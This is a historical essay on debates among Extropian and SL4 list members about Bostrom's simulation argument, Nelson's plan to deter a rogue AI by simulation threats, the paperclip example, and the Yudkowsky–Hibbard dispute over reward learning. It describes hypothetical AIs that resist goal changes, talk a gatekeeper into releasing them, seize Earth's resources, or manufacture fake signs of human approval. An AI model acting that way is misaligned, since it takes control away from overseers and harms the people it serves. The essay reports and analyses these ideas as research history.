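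None of the three statements may seem to hold in the wide range between those values. At fN = 1, for instance, half of all people are simulated. But because N is large, at least one of the statements still holds. If more than 1% of civilizations become posthuman, and more than 1% of those are interested in simulating their ancestors, then more than one civilization in 10,000 runs such simulations. If each of these runs a million, fN is above 100 and over 99% of people are simulated. A million is a small number for a civilization with planet-sized computers, so rejecting the first two statements leads to the third.

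The formula also assumes that doomed civilizations are about as populous, on average, as the histories that posthumans simulate. If doomed civilizations were far larger, their unsimulated inhabitants could outnumber everyone in simulations. In 2011, Bostrom and Kulczycki published *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, which repaired the argument and kept its original conclusion.

### Why it needs less than the Doomsday argument

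Bostrom used what he called a bland indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. If you know that x% of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your experiences makes them more or less likely to be simulated than anyone else's, your credence that you are simulated should be x%. He compared this to carrying a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If x% of the population carry it, you should think it x% likely that you do until you are tested, however much you differ from other people in other ways.

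The Doomsday argument requires a stronger premise. People who use it must treat themselves as a random sample of all humans, which means setting aside their knowledge that they live in the early twenty-first century. People wondering whether they are simulated have no such knowledge to set aside. Bostrom made the same distinction on Dai's everything-list on 2 December 2001, writing that the simulation argument puts only subjectively indistinguishable moments of experience in the same reference class. The published paper's premise is slightly stronger, since it also covers simulated people whose lives differ from yours, provided the differences tell you nothing about who is simulated, but it is still much weaker than the Doomsday argument's.

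Yudkowsky couldn't use his objections to the Doomsday argument against the simulation argument, because the simulation argument doesn't require anyone to infer how common their kind is from what they are. He had doubted that inference in March 1999.

### The Extropians' objections, December 2001

Members' first reactions to the draft had been mild. On 12 July 2001 Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute recommended it on the Extropians list. In the same exchange Yudkowsky said that Bostrom had arguments for a higher prior probability that we live in a simulation, but that nobody had found "any actual flaws in the Matrix yet". Three days later Chris Hibbert told the list that the argument was plausible but was no reason to change our behaviour.

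The December announcement brought more detailed criticism. Emlyn O'Regan misread the conclusion and asked for an explanation in words of one syllable. Bostrom replied on 2 December that people who think they are not in a simulation are left with either his first statement, which he called "really bad - ugh!", or his second, many versions of which would be very good. He added that the result did not rule out the Singularity or Yudkowsky's hope for a friendly AI Sysop.

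A Sysop would help to explain why posthumans might run no such simulations. On 15 March 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that people would control their own computing matter only through the Sysop, and that any attempt to violate citizens' rights with it would return an error. He joked that this made him more likely than most people to be a simulation, because he was one of the few historical figures who might consent to being simulated without knowing it. Anyone who expected a Sysop therefore had a reason to believe Bostrom's second statement. But that statement would have to hold for almost every posthuman civilization, not only for ours. If one civilization in 10,000 built the kind of broken AI that Yudkowsky described in 1999, and each such AI ran a million simulations, nearly everyone would be simulated.

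O'Regan replied the same day with several objections, including that the argument assumes a strongly materialist view of consciousness. Bostrom agreed on 3 December that it assumes substrate-independence, which he said had fairly wide support among philosophers of mind. Half an hour later, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that even this assumption was unnecessary, because it was enough that the universe enclosing ours can simulate a reality like ours. He added that we might lack all kinds of qualities that real beings have and, if we were simulations, we wouldn't know. His point shows only that we could be simulated, not that this is likely. The argument bases its estimate of a huge number of simulations on what civilizations like ours could do with computers, and if computers in our world could never be conscious, we would have no grounds for that estimate.

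O'Regan also doubted Bostrom's suggestion that simulating a posthuman civilization would take so much computing power that the simulators might end our world before it reached that stage. He argued that computing power might be unlimited in the simulators' universe, or that they might run our simulation more slowly when resources were short. Bostrom answered that we don't know that computing uses almost no resources there, and that simulators who slowed us down too far might lose interest and switch us off. When O'Regan took him to be arguing that we are almost certainly simulated, Bostrom said he wasn't and put the probability at less than 30%.

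Hal Finney objected on 3 December to Bostrom's assumption that readers would say they were not in a simulation, a question Finney considered very much open. Hanson had suggested that simulators would prefer interesting periods, so living in interesting times might be slight evidence that we are simulated, but we know very little about what our descendants would want. Samantha Atkins asked why posthumans would run ancestor-simulations at all. Bostrom suggested curiosity, art, nostalgia, the wish to act out the life of a historical figure, and research into alternative histories. He added that somebody might set up simulations and reward virtuous behaviour in them, so that anyone unsure whether they were simulated would have an extra reason to act morally.

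Eugene Leitl dismissed the argument with two words, "anthropic effect", and Bostrom asked him on 8 December to spell out the objection. Leitl had told Samantha Atkins earlier that day that we are certain to observe that we exist, so our existence is a biased sample of one and tells us almost nothing else. O'Regan replied that Bostrom takes our existence as given, rather than inferring anything from it, and asks what civilizations like ours might go on to do. O'Regan was right, and on 10 December Leitl admitted "somewhat sheepishly" that he didn't know what Bostrom's argument was.

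Rafal Smigrodzki proposed a fourth alternative on the Extropians list the same day. If reality consists of all of mathematics, worlds like ours may arise within it infinitely often without anyone simulating them. Most copies of us could then be unsimulated even if posthumans ran infinitely many ancestor-simulations. Smigrodzki called this metaphysics at its worst, but the proposal identifies a case that the paper leaves out, because an infinite world has no simple ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Bostrom's 2025 FAQ suggests comparing densities instead, by measuring the share of simulated people within a sphere and finding the value it approaches as the sphere grows. That works for an infinite space, but it is hard to see how to draw a sphere in a reality made of mathematics.

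### Weatherson's objection

In an article in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson attacked the last step of the argument. He described the article as a refutation in *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (Weatherson 2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He was willing to grant that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest, but denied that this should make you think you are simulated. The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. If someone who really sees a tree has better evidence than a simulated person to whom everything looks the same, then she has information about which group she belongs to, and the indifference principle doesn't apply to her.

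Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misread the principle and had given no sound argument against the correct reading. He also said that he did not accept that simulated people are in the majority, since nobody yet had grounds for ruling out any of the three statements. In the FAQ, Bostrom still distinguishes the argument from traditional brain-in-a-vat puzzles, which start from doubt about whether we can trust our senses. He assumes that the world is roughly as it appears and uses what we know about computing to argue that one of the three statements must be true.

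His estimate has become vaguer since 2001. He now gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to name a figure, partly because it would suggest false precision. He notes that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which of the three statements is true but disagree about which one, and he thinks many if not all of them are overconfident.

### The Sysop on SL4, December 2001

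The simulation argument reached SL4 within a week of Bostrom's announcement, but the discussion soon moved to another subject. The only message found from the thread is Jeff Bone's reply to Brian Atkins on 7 December 2001, with the subject line "Sysop yet again Re: New website: The Simulation Argument". Bone and Atkins discussed simulation as a tool for predicting disasters and as a possible place to live, but not whether we already live in one.

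Bone doubted that any mind could remove all risk. He recalled an actuary's analysis finding that people who never aged, fell ill or suffered deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them. To warn people in time, a Sysop would have to simulate the world in fine detail, and physics limits how accurate such a simulation can be. Atkins thought a superintelligence could predict earthquakes, if necessary by simulating the whole planet on a small part of its mass, but would more likely just prevent them. Bone then brought up nearby supernovae, clouds of dark matter and the collapse of the vacuum. He argued that a civilization running as a simulation on widely scattered hardware would be safer than one on a planet, but not perfectly safe. Atkins answered that a Sysop didn't need to be perfect, and that preventing even 10% of bad things would be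 worthwhile.

Atkins and Bone disagreed more deeply about Friendliness. Atkins said the institute was trying to build a "seed mind" with a low risk of being unfriendly, not a Sysop. The mind would decide for itself what to become, and if it stayed Friendly it would not become something "not worth the risks". Bone called this tautological. He had a point, because a mind that made a disastrous choice would by definition have stopped being Friendly, and Atkins's assurance left open how likely that was. Bone also thought that "the most perfect universe possible", Atkins's description of a Sysop's purpose, might be impossible to define in a way everyone could accept. He feared that people would put safety ahead of liberty and progress, as he thought they were already doing after the 11 September attacks.

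Atkins's main defence was that the alternatives were worse. He argued that if the institute held back, some other organization would release a riskier AI, by design or by accident. He thought the idea that nobody would ever build one was almost certainly a fantasy. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in April 2001 against a ban. Bone accepted Atkins's reasoning. He wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and called the institute's plan "the best shot we've got today".

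### Rolf Nelson's promise, 2007

In August 2007 Rolf Nelson brought simulation back to SL4 as a possible defence against a rogue AI. He asked what anybody could do in 2007 to influence a hostile superintelligence in 2040 if nothing could make its creation less likely. Nelson later wrote a paper for the institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.

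Nelson imagined two futures. In one, people build a Friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release an AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. This AI, much like the machine in Bostrom's paper on existential risk, is about to turn the Earth into computing matter to do it. Nelson proposed making a public promise now that, if the Friendly AI came first, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the goals and observations the rogue would have had, and run it until it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it became Friendly, but switch it off before it finished if it attacked.

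A real rogue AI would have read the promise on the Internet and could not be sure that it was not the copy, so it might spare humanity to further its own goal. Nelson's second proposal left the details to the Friendly AI. In 2050 it would work out which promise would have been most effective in 2007, and Nelson could then act as if he had made that promise.

In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case involving humans in 2004. Elga's Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, since he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender himself. He acknowledged that neither he nor his readers would accept such reasoning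 either, and said that nobody had ever changed how they lived after reading Bostrom's article. He asked whether an AI might reason differently.

In a draft of October 2007, Nelson gave a numerical example to show how little doubt the AI would need in order to spare humanity. The AI receives a payoff of 0.999 if it leaves people alone. If it takes everything, it receives 1 if it is not in a simulation and 0 if it is. Taking everything is therefore worth 1 − p on average, where p is the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation, so the AI does better by sparing humanity whenever p is greater than one in a thousand. The threshold is this low because people need only a tiny share of what a superintelligence could control. However, a Friendly AI could simulate only some of the many possible rogue AIs, so any particular one might reasonably put its chance of being simulated below one in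 a thousand.

Participants in the SL4 thread, including a member posting as Norman Noman, reworked the idea into a form of cooperation. In their version nobody gains an advantage by making a threat first. Friendly and rogue AIs simulate one another, and each has a reason to leave something for the other's goals in the futures where it wins.

Critics later objected, outside SL4, that a rogue AI could alter itself so that it ignored threats before it ever looked at the outside world. A Friendly AI simulating it would find this commitment already in place and would gain nothing by threatening it. The obvious counter is to punish such copies anyway. If the AI expects that, ignoring threats pays only if

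(chance of success by taking over) × (probability of not being simulated) > (chance of success by sparing humanity)

If the payoffs in Nelson's example are treated as chances of success, the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure that it was not simulated, and an AI that sure would defy the threat without altering itself. The objection therefore works only if the commitment would discourage people from running the simulations, which depends on how determined they were to punish machines that could no longer respond.

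Trusting the simulators is a problem in any case. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, pointed out that the rogue might doubt that anyone would build a Friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it, or that the Friendly AI could model the rogue accurately.

Nelson presented the plan only as a "last line of defense". *Things that could go wrong* (9 December 2007) lists six ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. It might consider the possibility but wrongly reject it. It might hold an axiom that its world is real, either because its programmers built the axiom in or because the AI evolved and acting on the axiom was useful. It might create many simulated copies of itself, so that it was more likely to be one of those than the copy in Nelson's test. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or they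 might forbid it to give in to manipulation of any kind.

In a comment on the post, Michael Vassar added that the AI might think another kind of simulation more likely, one in which friendly behaviour was not the best policy, and that people might be unable to keep the promise once they were safe. Nelson thought the plan would need a lot of luck. He judged its chance of success small but not negligible, and thought that, given the stakes, it was perhaps worth trying.

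## Bostrom and the list's community after 2003

In 2003 Bostrom, by then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, wrote two papers that bear on how to build superintelligence and how soon. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. He also warned that it might arrive suddenly, since the step from human-level AI to superintelligence looked much easier to him than reaching human level, and might take days.

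Bostrom took his remedy from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which he cited in writing that the machine's top goal should be "friendliness". He argued that a machine with this goal would keep it, because a machine that has goal X has no reason to adopt goal Y if it expects that doing so would make X less likely. As he acknowledged, this rules out only deliberate changes. It also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so the first choice of goal matters enormously. He doubted that confinement would help, and cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played an AI behind a text link and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it.

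Bostrom thought the designers could leave some moral questions to the machine by asking it how we would judge the possible outcomes if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Bostrom also repeated the argument both men had made in 2001 for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

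The other paper, *Astronomical Waste*, was about what is lost by delaying space colonization while stars burn energy that could support worthwhile lives. Bostrom cited an estimate, quoted in Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives in our galactic supercluster alone. He still concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, about as much as one percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay, but later writers often use it for the loss that extinction would cause, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes.

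The two papers are consistent, since *Ethical Issues* favours an early superintelligence only as a way to lower total risk. But anyone who thought making AI safe would take many decades could accept both arguments and still want to wait.

No SL4 message from 2003 about either paper has been found, but Bostrom did talk to the list's members on 18 September that year, as the guest in a live chat on SL4's IRC channel. No email from him to SL4 has been found either, so whether he posted there, and how often, is unknown. Even the Extropians list was labelling his messages "Non-member submission" by 18 September 2000. On that day Bostrom (2000), in *Telephone experiment*, offered its members a weekly hour when anyone could phone his Yale office to discuss ideas.

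### Who thought of the paperclips

Yudkowsky's earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, where he referred in passing to an intelligence that does nothing but manufacture paperclips. Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues* at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and put it on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's message predates the presentation, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, possibly before March. The earliest known SL4 discussion of the example dates from June 2004, when members already treated it as familiar.

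Yudkowsky believes he wrote a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* first gave the credit to Bostrom, later to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the example. In Bostrom's paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes produce one that looks arbitrary to us. Ough writes that Bostrom's machine was ordered to improve a paperclip factory's output, but the 2003 paper contains no such order.

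### Smiley faces, June 2006

SL4 members argued at length in 2006 about the failure Yudkowsky had in mind. On 4 June, in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent the list drafts of his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. He copied the message to the Extropians list and several others. One chapter covered cognitive biases that distort people's judgment of global risks. In the other, published as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

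He compared AI design to writing a chess program that plays better than its programmer. The programmer can't choose the moves, so he defines winning and lets the program search, which means he can't predict what it will do. With a superintelligence, the outcome then depends entirely on the goal. A designer can fail philosophically, by aiming at the wrong thing, or technically, by building a machine that does not do what the designer meant.

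Yudkowsky took his example of technical failure from a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result as the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, probably a legend, about a US Army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had cloudy skies and those without had sunny ones, so the network learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. He asked whether Hibbard's superintelligence would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

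Hibbard (2006) objected on SL4 the next day in *Two draft papers*. He wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so a molecular smiley face would not fool it. He had also replaced the idea in 2004 with a design that had two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to behave, with human happiness as its reward.

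Yudkowsky answered on SL4 on 6 June that the problem affects learning from examples and rewards in general. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers have no chance to mark them as wrong. By the time it can make them, there are so many that the trainers' frowns have little effect. He also argued that the AI will not inspect its own code and hand it back as faulty, because "The AI *is* the code".

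On 7 June Hibbard asked SL4 whether this was supposed to be a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. He wanted Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. Among other conditions, the machine would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so it would have no motive to kill unhappy ones. It would also average people's happiness, so it would gain nothing by adding more people.

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June by distinguishing the ability to tell things apart from the ability to classify them as the programmer wants. Suppose the training examples are human smiles, marked as good, and dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit these examples perfectly. They give different answers only when the machine is shown a smiley face, and nothing in the smiley face shows which rule the programmer had in mind. More computing power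 would not help, since a network the size of a planet would have learned the weather from the same photographs. He thought Hibbard's newer design had the same weakness, because the machine might come to value tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!".

Hibbard sent his last reply to SL4 on 15 June. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a particular algorithm, so the failure of one kind of network proves little about it. He argued that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

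Yudkowsky was right about the smiley faces. A machine can, without contradiction, know exactly how people classify something and still have learned to value something else. Rewarding it for agreement also gives it a reason to manufacture the signs of agreement. But he showed only that this could happen, not that it must, and Hibbard could fairly ask for more evidence than a story about tanks.

Hibbard's 2004 design also looks better now than it did then. It resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train one model to predict what people will approve of and then use its scores to train another. Developers now use this method for every major large language model. Ough credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at Bostrom's Oxford institute, with helping to create it. Yudkowsky's worry about counterfeit approval also applies to this method.

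Other members also discussed the drafts. On 8 June Hibbard continued the argument on SL4 with Robin Lee Powell. On 10 June Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, told the Extropians list that the biases chapter was excellent, but he was more critical of the AI chapter. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) includes a reply to part of the biases chapter, which he posted to SL4 on 26 August.

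### Institutes and summits

A few weeks before Yudkowsky circulated his drafts, Bostrom spoke at the first Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute hosted. In the transcript, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he presents much of his 2002 paper with a few changes. He had moved a badly programmed superintelligence from fourth to second on his list of possible sudden disasters, and he now included Friendly AI research among the things he thought worth considering, along with disease surveillance and asteroid mapping. This is only weak evidence that he had moved towards the institute's view, since he called the choice of entries partly arbitrary.

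Bostrom acknowledged that estimates of the risk were all "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", including his own 25%, John Leslie's 30% over five centuries and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% over one. He added that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. To explain why so few people worked on the subject, he described a survey in which people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

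In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Ough, one of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler joined later. Hanson became a research associate. The institute first worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a main subject only in the early 2010s. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as one chapter of a book about catastrophic risks.

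By March 2010 Bostrom was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, though it is unclear when he joined. He and Yudkowsky also wrote a handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, about the moral status of machines and how to make AI safe as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Ough considers their collaboration the point at which Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, more than three years after Oxford froze the institute's hiring. Staff blamed the university's bureaucracy, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at the institute, said it had suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Bostrom's *CV* lists him as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative since 2024.

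### The list empties

Posting on SL4 had stopped long before. From late 2006 much of its discussion moved to Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and from 2009 to LessWrong, which the Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. One former SL4 reader said he had commented on Overcoming Bias because many of the people he wanted to reach would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list. Wei Dai, who also moved to LessWrong, liked its voting and threaded comments.

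Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed in 2000 about how quickly an AI's intelligence would grow. Yudkowsky debated the same question with Hanson on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's successor later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). People still used SL4 for announcements. Fox (2008) posted a press release on 2 September in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* and asked members to promote the event on their blogs.

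On 13 March 2011 Gwern proposed closing the list. The few replies were mixed, so he sent a second message with figures showing that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times more active. He unsubscribed about a month later and said that only spam had arrived in the meantime.

Former members disagreed about how much they had lost. One remembered Nelson's deterrence idea, Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky, and Justin Corwin's reports on his own AI-box experiments. Gwern complained of repetition, weak moderation, and a member who kept misunderstanding basic computer science, and thought somebody should compile the best messages. Almost everyone wanted to keep the archive so they could still link to individual messages. Dai later put a copy on his own website.

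### Torres's history

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who was once a transhumanist, regards these communities as parts of one ideology. Torres calls it TESCREALism, for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius (2023) asked Torres how many people really believe in all seven.

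Torres argued that existential risk was a transhumanist idea from the start, because it originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilization. Bostrom's formal definition does not mention posthumans, but he considered it an existential disaster if humans survived without becoming posthuman, so Torres is right in substance. Torres also said that transhumanists at first wanted a posthuman future partly because they hoped to live in it, and that their attention shifted to the far future during the 2000s. Bostrom's papers fit this account. In 2001 he left open whether a good outcome has to include people already alive, and in *Astronomical Waste* he based the utilitarian case on the immense number of people who might live later.

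Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of 10⁵² future digital lives, cutting existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth more than a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people. Torres's moral objection is that such numbers make present lives look trivial. Torres also holds that this ideology and the profit motive together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, though not work on AI in general.

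Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine from 2007 to 2010, replied that many of the transhumanists he met in those years considered themselves ordinary liberals, and that he had rarely come across the idea of sacrificing the living to imaginary future people. He cited Goertzel as an example of a humanist who wants to help everyone. Torres agreed that transhumanists vary, but said that the term was meant to capture the worst parts of these movements and that those parts had become the most influential.

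In January 2023, Bostrom published a message he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, after learning that Torres was likely to publish it. In the message, he had written that black people are less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He apologized and said he completely repudiated it. Torres and other critics took the message and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics motivates longtermism.

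Shared origins are good evidence about who influenced whom and what they hoped for, but they cannot settle whether an argument is sound. Bostrom's calculation assumes that possible people count as actual people do and that tiny probabilities of vast gains should govern our choices. It fails if either assumption is false. Yudkowsky's point about the smiley faces does not depend on these assumptions, because a machine with the wrong goal could kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to worry without counting future lives.
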